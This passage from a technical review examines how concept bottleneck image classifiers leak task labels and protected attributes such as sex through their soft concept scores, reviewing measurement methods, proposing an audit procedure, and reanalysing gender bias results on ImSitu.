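| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle with true concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, whichever concept it was. Its single score must have carried much information about the grade beyond what the named concept contains. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the other two methods do not push the encoder to include this extra information, because they train it without the task label. However, the sequential model also had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts. The differences were small, but they are consistent with the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues later found in sequential models.

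All of this is task leakage. Joint training pushes the encoder to include sex in its concept scores only if sex helps predict the label, but then sex is as useful to the model as any other information about the task.

Giving the concept loss more weight reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Parisini and colleagues trained models with different values of this weight, $\lambda$, and compared how much information about the task the concept scores and the concept labels contained. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, then levelled off above zero. At values above about 10, the models often learned the task poorly.

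A label predictor that is too simple can also increase leakage. If the true label depends on a combination of concepts that a weighted sum cannot express, joint training can encode that combination in the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues tested this by adding nonlinear terms to the rule that determines the label while keeping a linear label predictor, and leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. Developers usually choose linear label predictors to make a model easier to understand, but this choice can make the scores harder to interpret.

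### Missing concepts

The incentive is greatest when the concept list lacks something the task requires. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with three independent random numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The model received seven features computed from the numbers, such as $x + \sin x$.

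A predictor given only the true labels for $x$ and $y$ can determine the answer in half of cases. The answer is yes when both labels are positive, which happens in a quarter of cases, and no when both are negative, which happens in another quarter. In the remaining half, the answer depends on $z$, so the predictor has to guess. If we pair a random yes case with a random no case, the probability that both require a guess is ½ × ½ = ¼, and the predictor ranks such pairs correctly half the time. It ranks every other pair correctly, so its AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network on these two labels and got exactly this figure.

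A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. It had no score for $z$, so information about $z$ had to pass through the scores for $x$ and $y$. Each score predicted whether $z$ was positive with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers are independent and a score that carried only its own concept would give 0.5. The two scores still predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so checking only those figures would have shown little sign of a problem.

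Leaving sex off a concept list can create the same situation. In the earlier example, where "frying" was a more common label for women than for men in photographs with identical concepts, sex corresponds to $z$. Although the omission was meant to make the model fair, joint training can reduce prediction error by encoding sex in the scores for other concepts. The experiment with $z$ did not involve people, but the training objective would be the same.

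Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete in practice, and defends some leakage on that ground. He notes that even label-free models, which can have thousands of concepts, tend to be less accurate than standard networks, and infers that their lists lack information that the images contain. When Parisini and colleagues removed a substantial share of the concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Increasing the weight of the concept loss was generally not enough to prevent it.

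### Extra dimensions and decorrelation

Giving the missing information its own place in the bottleneck may not keep it out of the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unnamed number to the bottleneck of the two-concept model, hoping that it would represent $z$ and leave the other two scores with only their own concepts. Over repeated training runs, the new number predicted whether $z$ was positive with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4, which means it captured $z$ in some runs and not in others. The scores for $x$ and $y$ still predicted $z$ with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The task loss depends only on whether the information reaches the label predictor, so training does not favor the unnamed number over the named scores.

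Concept whitening makes the parts of the bottleneck uncorrelated with one another. In one test of the method, the model had to decide whether a digit was less than 4, with "is 1" and "is 2" as named concepts and "is 3" left out. After whitening, all three concepts could still be predicted from any part of the bottleneck.

Whitening did not rule out leakage, for two reasons. First, the purity check summarised each concept's many internal values as one number, while the label predictor could use all of them. Second, two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent. If $U$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then $U$ and $U^2$ have zero correlation, yet $U$ determines $U^2$. Whitening also compares the parts of the bottleneck only with one another, so it does not test whether any of them is related to sex.

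### Two scores that reveal sex

In the earlier stove example, one accurate score revealed the cook's sex. With two scores, even a linear label predictor can work it out. Suppose that stoves and ovens always appear together in a set of photographs, so the two concepts share one true value $c$, which is 1 if they are present and 0 if not. Let $a$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and suppose that $a$ is independent of $c$. The encoder outputs

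$$s_1 = 0.3 + 0.6c - 0.2a \quad \text{for "stove"}, \qquad s_2 = 0.1 + 0.6c + 0.2a \quad \text{for "oven"}.$$

| Stove and oven | Person | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Rounded scores | $s_2 - s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0, 0 | −0.2 |
| Absent | Woman | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| Present | Man | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1, 1 | −0.2 |
| Present | Woman | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1, 1 | 0.2 |

After rounding at 0.5, every score is correct, and the rounded scores reveal nothing about sex. But the soft scores determine it exactly:

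$$a = \frac{s_2 - s_1 + 0.2}{0.4}$$

A linear label predictor can compute this with a weight of 2.5 on "oven", a weight of −2.5 on "stove" and a constant of 0.5. More generally, if it gives the scores weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, their contribution to the prediction is

$$w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 = \text{constant} + 0.6\,(w_1 + w_2)\,c + 0.2\,(w_2 - w_1)\,a.$$

The effect of sex disappears only when the two weights are equal. A person who read the weights would see only two kitchen appliances.

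Decorrelating the scores would not help here. If half the cooks are women, the sum of the scores, $0.4 + 1.2c$, and their difference, $-0.2 + 0.4a$, are uncorrelated. Replacing the scores with these two numbers would give one that depends on the appliances and another that depends only on sex.

### Why the concept loss permits this

The concept loss compares each score with its label but does not compare men's scores with women's. In the example, the cross-entropy for the two concepts together is $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.7 \approx 0.462$ for every photograph, so an auditor who compared the total concept loss for men and women would find no difference.

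*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes leakage in terms of information. Training with a concept loss increases $I(\hat C_j; C_j)$, the information a score carries about its own concept, but does not limit $I(\hat C_j; X \mid C_j)$, everything else the score reveals about the input. A representation could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss, provided the concept could be read from it.

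Cross-entropy slightly penalizes differences between groups. If the encoder in the example gave both concepts 0.8 when present and 0.2 when absent, for men and women alike, the concept loss would be 0.446 instead of 0.462. But joint training also minimizes the task loss, which can fall when the scores reveal the person's sex. In the earlier example where every photograph showed the same appliances and the label was "frying" for 70% of the women and 40% of the men, knowing the sex lowers the best possible task loss from 0.688 to 0.642. This reduction of 0.046 is larger than the weighted saving in concept loss, $0.016\lambda$, unless $\lambda$ is above about 2.9.

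Cross-entropy also pushes scores towards 0 and 1, since the loss for a concept that is present is zero only when its score equals 1. The differences between groups shrink as training continues, but keeping them also adds less to the loss. Suppose the scores in the bottom two rows of the table were 0.99 and 0.97 instead of 0.9 and 0.7. Replacing both with 0.98 would then reduce the loss by only 0.0001. A label predictor could still recover the person's sex from the original scores, though it would need weights ten times as large. A penalty on large weights may prevent that, so very confident scores offer some protection when the label predictor receives them as probabilities.

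This protection fails in several situations. If the model passes on logits, the scores 0.99 and 0.97 become 4.6 and 3.5, and the difference between them is large again. If developers stop training early, many scores remain well short of 0 and 1. Scores also stay away from 0 and 1 when an image is ambiguous, because the score that minimises cross-entropy is the probability that the concept is present given the image. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so even an ideal encoder trained on perfect labels might give erythema scores further from 0 and 1 there, and those scores would then carry information about skin tone. Label-free CBMs lack the push towards 0 and 1 altogether, because their scores are trained to match CLIP's continuous ones.

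Experiments on task leakage are consistent with this account. In the parity experiment, every concept label was 0, so training pushed every score in the same direction, but the remaining differences between scores were enough to predict the task with 69% accuracy. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used three concepts whose true labels predicted the task with 74.5% accuracy. Unbounded scores for the same concepts gave 95.9%, and scores bounded between 0 and 1 gave 89.5%.

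High concept accuracy is weak evidence against leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on generated pictures of shapes, and both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When they replaced every concept score with its true value, one model was as accurate as a label predictor trained on true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Their training differed only in the weight of the concept loss, which was ten times smaller for the model that fell short.

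### Which architectures leak most

Comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that leakage increases with the amount of information a model can represent for each concept. Parisini and colleagues found more task leakage in models that pass on logits than in models that pass on probabilities, and increasing $\lambda$ did not reduce it as far in the logit models. Concept embedding models, which use a vector for each concept, carried extra task information at every setting tested. A stronger concept loss made these vectors contain more information about the other concepts, whereas in ordinary CBMs it reduced such leakage.

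Almudévar and colleagues came closest to testing attribute leakage. They chose a factor that was not on the concept list and was irrelevant to the task, then measured how much a model's internal representation reduced uncertainty about that factor when the concept labels were already known. The factor was vertical position in MPI3D, a dataset showing a robot arm holding an object, and orientation in Shapes3D, which shows an object in a room.

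| Uncertainty removed | Vertical position (MPI3D) | Orientation (Shapes3D) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 11.3% | 42.7% |
| CBM | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 15.5% | 40.9% |
| Energy-based CBM | 6.2% | 46.4% |

The energy-based CBM searches for the combination of concepts and label that best fits the image. All the concept models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy on both datasets, yet they still retained information irrelevant to both the concepts and the task. These experiments did not include any protected attribute, but a model could retain a person's sex in the same way even if its task has nothing to do with sex. Which model retains more also depends on the data. For factors relevant to the task, the concept embedding model retained far more than the CBM on MPI3D, slightly less on Shapes3D and about the same on photographs of birds.

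In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) gave every training image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image and retrained several models with the correct task labels. The concept labels then carried no information about the images, so a model that relied on their meaning should have been right 1% of the time on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A CBM with hard scores was right 1.0% of the time, and a stochastic CBM, which models how concepts vary together, was right 5.0% of the time. A label-free CBM, the type of model Tong and colleagues used to classify activities, was right 65.3% of the time, about as often as with the correct concepts.

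The model had 892 concepts, and its scores were in effect 892 arbitrary measurements of features from a strong image network, much like the random surfaces in the MNIST experiment. The method also rescales the scores to a common spread before passing them to the label predictor, which enlarges small differences. Developers would not deploy this exact model, because Park had to switch off the filter that discards badly learned concepts to avoid losing all of them. But a score can pass that filter, which checks whether the score follows its concept, and still carry information about the person in the photograph.

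## How can leakage of a protected attribute be measured?

Almost every published measure of leakage concerns the task label. Most of these measures would also work for sex or race, with the attribute $A$ in place of the label $Y$. But many of them use only the concept scores. Information in the scores may never affect a decision, so an auditor has to examine the predictions as well.

### Measures of task leakage

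The most direct approach is to estimate $I(Y; \hat C \mid C)$, which defines task leakage. It is a difference between two entropies. Entropy, written $H$, measures in bits how uncertain a quantity is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something already known has an entropy of 0.

$$I(Y; \hat C \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat C, C)$$

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concept labels, and the other receives the concept scores as well. For each classifier, they estimate the remaining uncertainty about the label by averaging $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label over new examples. If this average is 0.9 bits for the first classifier and 0.6 for the second, the estimated leakage is 0.3 bits.

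The method was tested on artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly every configuration, but they depended on the type of classifier. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though true leakage cannot be negative. Each classifier's average loss tends to overstate the remaining uncertainty, so the difference between the two losses can be too high or too low.

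Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, had already used the same formula to find out where leakage occurs. They fit a decision tree to the true concept labels, so that each leaf holds examples the tree could not usefully separate further. Then they let the soft scores for the concepts on that path split the leaf again, with the same minimum number of examples per leaf. The examples in a leaf share the same labels for those concepts, so any improvement must come from the extra information in the scores. If the split sends shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the leaf's examples into two groups, the leakage is the drop in average uncertainty about the label:

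$$H_{\text{leaf}} - p_1 H_1 - p_2 H_2$$

Here $H_{\text{leaf}}$ is the uncertainty in the leaf before the split, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the uncertainties within the two groups.

Suppose a leaf of a decision tree holds 100 photographs with a stove, half labelled "frying" and half "boiling", so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Splitting the leaf at a "stove" score of 0.85 produces two groups of 50, one with 45 "frying" photographs and the other with 45 "boiling". The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the score leaked 0.53 bits about the label. The method can miss information that is spread thinly over many scores, because each split uses only one.

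The concepts-task leakage score of Parisini and colleagues compares the scores with the labels instead of combining them. In essence, it is

$$\frac{I(\hat C; Y) - I(C; Y)}{H(Y)},$$

the extra information in the scores as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. Their interconcept leakage score makes a similar comparison between concepts, to find out whether the representation of "stove" reveals more about "oven" than the true labels would justify. They estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, so they do not have to choose a classifier.

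Debole and colleagues use classification performance instead of mutual information. In the CelebA comparison described earlier, they rated each linear classifier by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. Let $\text{gap}_\ell$ be the advantage in F1 of concept scores over concept labels when the classifiers receive only the $\ell$ concepts least correlated with the label, out of $k$. The measure is then

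$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_1^{\text{labels}}(\ell)$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the highest possible value 1. The idea behind the measure is that concepts unrelated to the label should not predict it, so if their scores do, the information came from somewhere else.

A value near zero does not rule out leakage. Debole and colleagues point out that a linear classifier may miss information that a score encodes nonlinearly. The measure also detects leakage only where the scores outperform the labels. On the bird photographs, a label-free CBM identified species about as well as a standard CBM (F1 of 0.68 and 0.69), although its scores matched the human concept labels far less well. But its measured leakage was only 0.01, probably because the human labels predict the species so well that scores rarely beat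 them.

In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) describe leakage as occurring when relevant information does not support a model's decision, and they propose a metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, to quantify it. In a linear label predictor, a concept's contribution is its weight times its score. A measure of irrelevant contributions should pick out "clay" in the gender classifier of Tong and colleagues. It would be less useful for a "stove" score that reveals the cook's sex to a model that recognises frying, because stoves are relevant to frying.

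The last two tests come from Park. One, described earlier, retrains a model on shuffled concept labels. It shows how much a type of model can leak, but the auditor has to train a new model and learns little about the one already in use.

The other test keeps the trained model and compares its accuracy with its own concept scores and with the correct values of all concepts:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{own}} = \Pr\big(f(\hat C) = Y\big), \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{all}} = \Pr\big(f(C) = Y\big)$$

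If the label predictor relies on what the concepts mean, replacing predicted concept scores with correct values should improve its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of a CBM with hard scores from 62.0% to 75.1% but sharply lowered that of a label-free CBM. A label-free CBM has no standard score for "present", so Park used the average score of the training images with that concept label. Some of the drop may have occurred because the label predictor was not trained on such combinations of average scores.

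### Adapting the measures to a protected attribute

The CelebA experiment of Debole and colleagues, in which gender was the label, is a published measurement of this kind. For a model with a different task, the formulas below are adaptations of the task measures. The simplest follows the concepts-task leakage score:

$$L_A = \frac{I(\hat C; A) - I(C; A)}{H(A)}$$

In the earlier example with a stove and an oven, the concept labels contain no information about the cook's sex, but the two soft scores determine it, so $L_A$ is 1. Rounding the scores reduces $L_A$ to 0.

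$L_A$ can also be zero when information is leaking. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(\hat C; A) - I(C; A) = I(\hat C; A \mid C) - I(C; A \mid \hat C).$$

The first term on the right is attribute leakage. The second is the information about the attribute that the concept labels contain but the encoder loses. Suppose the "necktie" labels carry 0.2 bits about sex, but the encoder has not learned to detect neckties and gives every photograph the same "necktie" score. If the "stove" score leaks 0.2 bits, the two terms cancel and $L_A$ is 0. An auditor should therefore also estimate $I(\hat C; A \mid C)$ directly, by comparing a probe that receives only the concept labels with one that also receives the scores.

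A weak probe on the scores underestimates leakage, and a weak probe on the labels overestimates it, because information that the labels also contain then appears to come only from the scores. Overestimation is a particular risk when there are hundreds of concepts and few annotated photographs.

Comparing the probes' accuracies is simpler than estimating information, but it can miss leakage. Suppose 70% of the people in a dataset are men, and a score divides their photographs into two groups, one 90% male and the other 55% male. The best guess is "man" in both groups, so a probe that uses the score is still only 70% accurate, even though the score carries 0.11 bits of information about sex. Training and testing the probe on equal numbers of men and women avoids the problem in this example.

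For the decision-tree method, the auditor also has to fit the first tree to predict sex instead of the task label. Otherwise, a leaf may mix photographs that the concept labels could have separated by sex. For a label-free CBM, every measure that uses $C$ requires people to annotate a sample of photographs, which the design was meant to avoid.

### How much the predictions reveal

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured how much a model's output reveals about gender. They trained a classifier, which they call an attacker, to predict the gender of the person in a photograph without access to the photograph. Dataset leakage, $\lambda_D$, is the attacker's accuracy when it is given the true task labels, and model leakage, $\lambda_M$, is its accuracy when it is given the model's predictions. Dataset leakage measures how strongly gender correlates with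 the task in the data and, despite its name, does not involve concepts.

Suppose a dataset has two equally common verbs, "lifting" and "frying", and men appear in 60% of the lifting photographs and 40% of the frying photographs. The best strategy for guessing gender from the verb is to guess "man" for lifting and "woman" for frying, which is right 60% of the time. If men appear in 70% of the photographs that a model calls "lifting" and 30% of those it calls "frying", the same strategy applied to the model's predictions is right 70% of the time.

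The difference of 10 percentage points understates the problem, because the true labels have no errors and the model's predictions do. Random errors would make the predictions less informative about gender. If the model is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, the photographs that it calls "lifting" are a mixture of 80% real lifting and 20% frying. The share of men among them is $0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 56\%$, so a guess from these predictions would be right 56% of the time. Bias amplification compares the model with this figure:

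$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

Here $a$ is the model's performance, and $\lambda_D(a)$ is the dataset leakage after randomly changing the true labels until they match that performance. Wang and colleagues, and later Tong and colleagues, use F1 for $a$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 70 − 56 = 14 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to ordinary neural networks that recognised objects in COCO. They also trained a network on a subset in which each object appeared about equally often with men and with women.

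| Gender guessed correctly from | All training images | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 67.7% | 53.2% |
| True labels with random errors | 60.5% | 52.9% |
| Network's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% |
| Bias amplification (percentage points) | 9.9 | 10.4 |

Balancing the images removed most of the dataset leakage but did not reduce bias amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks still relied on unlabelled features. For example, if children often appear in photographs of cooking, and appear more often with women than with men, a network that associates children with cooking will predict cooking too often for women.

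Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the network's logits, but only present-or-absent labels when they measured dataset leakage. Logits can reveal gender through small differences in confidence, even when the final answers are the same, so some of the amplification in the table may come from this richer input. Tong and colleagues make a fairer comparison by repeating the calculation with predicted labels in place of the true ones, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

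Second, real errors are rarely random. Suppose four verbs are equally common, and men appear in 60% of the photographs of lifting and pushing but 40% of those of frying and stirring. A model is right half the time and otherwise always confuses lifting with pushing or frying with stirring, equally often for men and women. Gender can still be guessed from its predictions 60% of the time. If the same number of errors were spread at random over the other three verbs, the figure would be 53.3%. The measured amplification is therefore 6.7 points, although the model treats men and women alike. The effect can be large when a model is often wrong and usually confuses similar activities.

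Bias amplification in a CBM also does not show how the protected attribute reaches the final prediction, because proxy concepts, group-dependent concept labels, attribute leakage and side channels can all contribute to it.

### Present in the scores, used in the prediction

If a probe can recover sex from the concept scores, the scores contain information about sex, but the label predictor may not use it. In the stove-and-oven example, a probe would identify sex every time, yet sex has no effect on the prediction if both scores have the same weight.

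A probe that fails to find leakage is weaker evidence than one that finds it, because a more flexible probe might succeed. Suppose every photograph shows a stove and an oven, and the encoder shifts each of the two concept scores up or down by 0.1. It shifts both scores in the same direction for men and in opposite directions for women, with the direction varying at random. Neither score reveals sex by itself. A logistic regression on both scores would give every person a 50% chance of being a woman, but a small neural network could recover sex perfectly.

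A linear label predictor can still use such information. If it outputs "frying" only when the two scores add up to more than 0.1 above their usual total, it will do so for half the men and none of the women. A probe can therefore miss information that affects the decision even when it has the same form as the label predictor.

Wang and colleagues therefore treat the leakage they measure as a lower bound on the true leakage. On COCO, an attacker with one layer guessed gender correctly 68.8% of the time, while attackers with two or four layers were correct 70.5% to 71.0% of the time. That gap is small, but for a new model it is harder to know in advance which kind of attacker to use.

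Strong probes can also give misleading results. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies text classifiers and proves that a probe for one attribute may rely on other features even when it has no need to. For example, suppose a network represents each person by two numbers, one for gender and one for profession, and the first separates women from men perfectly. A gender probe then needs only the first number, but common training methods favour the boundary furthest from the nearest examples, and that boundary may depend on profession too.

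Suppose there are two women, at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two men, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), where the first number represents gender and the second represents profession. A boundary based on gender alone is 1 unit from the nearest people. A boundary that weights both numbers equally is 1.41 units from all four, so training selects it. The resulting probe relies on profession as much as on gender.

A probe can predict gender from a CBM's concept scores even if the network responds only to something correlated with gender. For example, the "stove" score may respond to aprons, which may be more common in photographs of women. If the concept labels do not record aprons, this counts as attribute leakage, because the score reveals information about gender that the labels do not contain. The score could also leak gender because the encoder responds to the cook's face, and a probe cannot distinguish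 these two causes.

The same flaw affects amnesic probing, a method for testing whether a classifier uses an attribute. It erases whatever the probe relied on and checks whether the classifier becomes less accurate. In the example above, the erasure would move a woman at (3, 1) to (1, −1) and so reverse the sign of the number for her profession. A classifier that used only profession would now get her profession wrong, and the auditor would conclude that it had been using gender. Kumar and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which a probe predicts gender no better than chance from a value that a classifier computes partly from gender.

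These problems are easier to avoid in a CBM than in an ordinary network because a CBM's label predictor is separate and usually small. An auditor can change the concept scores and see how the prediction changes, without using a probe to decide what to erase.

### An audit in four steps

This procedure adapts the methods above, using sex as the example protected attribute. An auditor needs photographs that the developers did not use for training, with concept labels, task labels and a record of each person's protected attribute. The order of the steps matters because each one provides a baseline for the next.

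1. **Labels.** Compare how often each concept occurs among men and among women, then train a probe to predict sex from all the concept labels together. Repeat both among photographs with the same task label, because an association that disappears there may reflect the activity itself. Any success at this step comes from proxy concepts or group-dependent labels.

2. **Scores.** Train the same kinds of probe on the scores alone and on the scores and labels together. Use exactly the numbers that the label predictor receives, including logits and any side channel. Try at least one nonlinear probe. Then shuffle the records of sex among the people and repeat the whole calculation several times, to find out how large an estimate can arise by chance. A real estimate well above that range is evidence of attribute leakage, or of a side channel if the extra information disappears when the probe receives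 only the concept scores.

3. **Predictions.** Measure how well sex can be guessed from the model's predicted labels, and compare this with true labels that contain the same number of errors. Making those errors follow the model's usual confusions between classes, with the same error rates for men and women, avoids the problem in the four-verb example. Compare the error rates for men and women as well, since equalized odds depends on them. If step 2 found leakage but men and women with the same task label receive each prediction equally often, the label predictor may not be using the leaked information.

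4. **Interventions.** Replace every concept score with the average score, over men and women together, of photographs that have the same label for that concept. Hold any side channel at a fixed value, and recompute the predictions. They now depend only on the concept labels, so if sex has become harder to guess from them, the information removed from the scores or the side channel had been affecting decisions.

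The replacement in step 4 also corrects the encoder's ordinary mistakes, which may differ between men and women. To separate the two effects, the auditor can repeat the replacement using averages over photographs with the same rounded score. This keeps the mistakes and removes only the differences among scores that round to the same value. The auditor should replace all the scores at once before testing them individually, because several scores may carry the information jointly.

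A clear change after an intervention is stronger evidence of leakage than no change is of its absence. Parisini and colleagues make this point about tests of task leakage. When accuracy falls after an experimenter supplies correct concept values, leakage is a likely cause, but many leaky models pass the test. An audit for leakage of sex has the same weakness, because the leaked information may be too weak to change any final answer on one set of photographs but could still decide close cases in another. The auditor should therefore also record how far the predicted probabilities move.

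## How much gender bias remained in the ImSitu experiment?

Tong and colleagues ran what is probably the most direct test of whether gender still affects a CBM's predictions when its task is unrelated to gender. They trained their activity classifier on ImSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with the main activity, the people, objects and places involved, and the role of each. The CBM's bias amplification was only about half a percentage point lower than that of a similar classifier without a bottleneck.

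### The photographs and the three classifiers

The gender labels came from the annotators' word for whoever was performing the activity. Words such as "man", "boy" and "groom" counted as male, and "woman", "girl" and "bride" as female. Tong and colleagues kept the 200 most common activities, which left 20,792 photographs, 10,794 male and 9,998 female. Individual activities were less balanced. On average, 61.54% of an activity's photographs showed its more common gender, so someone who knew only the true activity could guess the person's gender correctly about 61.5% of the time.

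GPT-3 generated the concepts, and the first three filters left 1,976 of them, mostly objects and places such as "kettle", "whiteboard" and "soccer ball". A last filter removed concepts that matched none of the photographs well. CLIP then scored each photograph on the remaining concepts, and a sparse linear label predictor assigned it one of the 200 activities.

For comparison, Tong and colleagues tested two classifiers that use CLIP without concepts. Zero-shot CLIP, which is not trained on ImSitu, picks the activity whose name best matches the photograph. The direct classifier is a single layer trained on CLIP's image vector. Bias amplification is how much better gender can be guessed from a model's predictions than from equally accurate predictions with random errors.

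| Classifier | Accuracy | Bias amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 30.74% | 7.12 |
| Direct classifier on CLIP features | 44.10% | 8.68 |
| CBM | 41.51% | 8.19 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and bias amplification by 0.49 points, about 6% of the direct classifier's total. The reduction in bias amplification is uncertain because the figures are averages over five runs, with no error bars. Even if the test had used all 20,792 photographs, a guessing rate of around 60% would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because both classifiers were tested on the same photographs, but 0.49 points is a small difference.

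Wang and colleagues measured 20.5 points for an ordinary network on ImSitu. This figure is not comparable with the CBM's 8.19 points, because their attacker received logits and they used a different selection of photographs. The CBM's logits might reveal considerably more about gender than its final answers do.

### Why the bottleneck removed so little

CLIP's score for a concept is the product of the image's vector and the concept's vector. With enough concepts, someone can work backwards from the scores to the image vector. Suppose an image vector has just two numbers, $(u, v)$, and the two concepts have the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The scores are

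$$s_1 = u, \qquad s_2 = 0.6u + 0.8v,$$

so $v = (s_2 - 0.6 s_1)/0.8$, and the scores contain everything that was in the image vector.

The concept scores very probably preserve all the information in CLIP's image vector, including whatever it reveals about gender. The version of CLIP in this experiment produces vectors of 512 numbers, so the scores for 512 concepts are enough to recover the image vector if none of the concepts' vectors is a weighted sum of the others. At least 1,000 concepts must have survived the last filter, because Tong and colleagues later tested a version that kept the 1,000 highest scores for each photograph. They also describe the model as essentially a transformation from CLIP's space into a space of concepts.

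The main restriction comes later, from the penalty that sets most of the label predictor's weights to zero. This helps explain why the CBM behaved so much like the direct classifier.

However, not all of the gender information in the scores is attribute leakage. Correct labels for a thousand concepts, including neckties and blouses, might identify a person's gender in many photographs. The presence of gender information also does not show how much of it the label predictor used.

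### The frying photograph

Tong and colleagues illustrate leakage with a photograph that the CBM correctly classified as "frying". 332 concepts made a non-zero contribution (weight times score) to that prediction. The largest contributions came from "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven", but the 307 smallest added up to about as much as the top eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25 contributions to each activity, the prediction changed to "cooking", and "frying" came second.

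A reader who saw only the 25 most important concepts would therefore miss the hundreds of other concepts whose small contributions together determined the answer. Tong and colleagues conclude that these concepts jointly encode "a hidden distribution" that can significantly affect the prediction.

The small contributions may be less informative than that suggests. CLIP's scores in this experiment mostly fell between about 0.1 and 0.25, so even a concept that is absent from a photograph gets a score well above zero. If 300 concepts each had a weight of 0.1 and a score of 0.15 in every photograph, and the label predictor received those scores unadjusted, they would always add 4.5 to the total for "frying". Deleting them could change the answer even though they carried no information about the particular photograph. Replacing each small contribution with its average over all photographs, instead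 of deleting it, would test this.

The example also cannot show a difference between men and women, because it is a single photograph. Some of the 307 concepts may respond to the cook's gender, while others may be weak but legitimate evidence of frying. An experimenter could test whether the small contributions carry gender into the decision by adding them up for many photographs of men and women frying, and checking whether they favour "frying" more for one group. Tong and colleagues did not report such a test.

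### Other explanations for the bias

The main evidence for leakage comes from the baseline results. Most of the concepts have nothing to do with gender, yet the CBM amplified bias almost as much as the direct classifier, so Tong and colleagues suggest that "information leakage may be occurring". They did not measure how well the concept scores predict gender. They trained a version of the CBM to predict gender so that they could rank the concepts, but they did not report its accuracy. Without human labels for the same concepts, even a high accuracy would not have shown whether the gender information came from leakage or from proxy concepts.

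Proxy concepts play some part. Besides clothing, the ranking linked "a football" and "a surgeon" to men, and "a nurse", "a midwife" and "a blow dryer" to women. If blow dryers appear more often in photographs of women, a correct score for "a blow dryer" will push the model towards activities more common among women. Many such weak associations could add up to a substantial effect.

Some of the remaining bias may also come from CLIP's own associations. Zero-shot CLIP had a bias amplification of 7.12 points without any training on ImSitu, and Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP was already biased. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a CLIP-based gender classifier on CelebA associated the internal concept "bearded" with men, "glasses" with men more moderately, and "blondes" with women, and manipulating those concepts confirmed the pattern.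 But beards, and perhaps glasses, are more common among the men in such photographs, so the result does not show whether CLIP is biased or is using an accurate proxy. In a CBM that takes its scores from CLIP, a biased score counts as leakage only if scores are judged against what a careful human annotator would have recorded.

Some of the measured amplification may come from the CBM confusing similar activities equally often for men and women, as in the earlier example with four verbs. The CBM was wrong 58% of the time, and many of its mistakes were probably of this kind, such as predicting "cooking" instead of "frying".

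A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If random errors are spread over all 200 activities and the model's F1 is close to its accuracy, labels with as many errors as the CBM's would allow someone to guess gender correctly about 55% of the time:

$$0.415 \times 61.5\% + 0.585 \times 50\% \approx 55\%.$$

Adding the 8.2 points of amplification gives about 63% for the CBM's actual predictions. The equivalent figures are about 64% for the direct classifier and 61% for zero-shot CLIP. If a model makes the same mistakes for men and women, its predictions can't reveal more about gender than the true activities do (61.5%). Such mistakes could therefore account for up to 6 or 7 of the CBM's 8.2 points, and possibly for all of zero-shot CLIP's 7.1.

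The CBM's remaining point or two would have to come from treating men and women differently, but the estimate is too rough to be sure it is real. There is other evidence that models trained on ImSitu exaggerate its associations. Wang and colleagues note that women appear cooking twice as often as men in the dataset, while trained models predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men. Mistakes unrelated to gender would usually weaken such an association. Comparing error rates for men and women within each activity would separate the two effects, but Tong and colleagues preferred bias amplification because they consider it a better measure of systematic bias.

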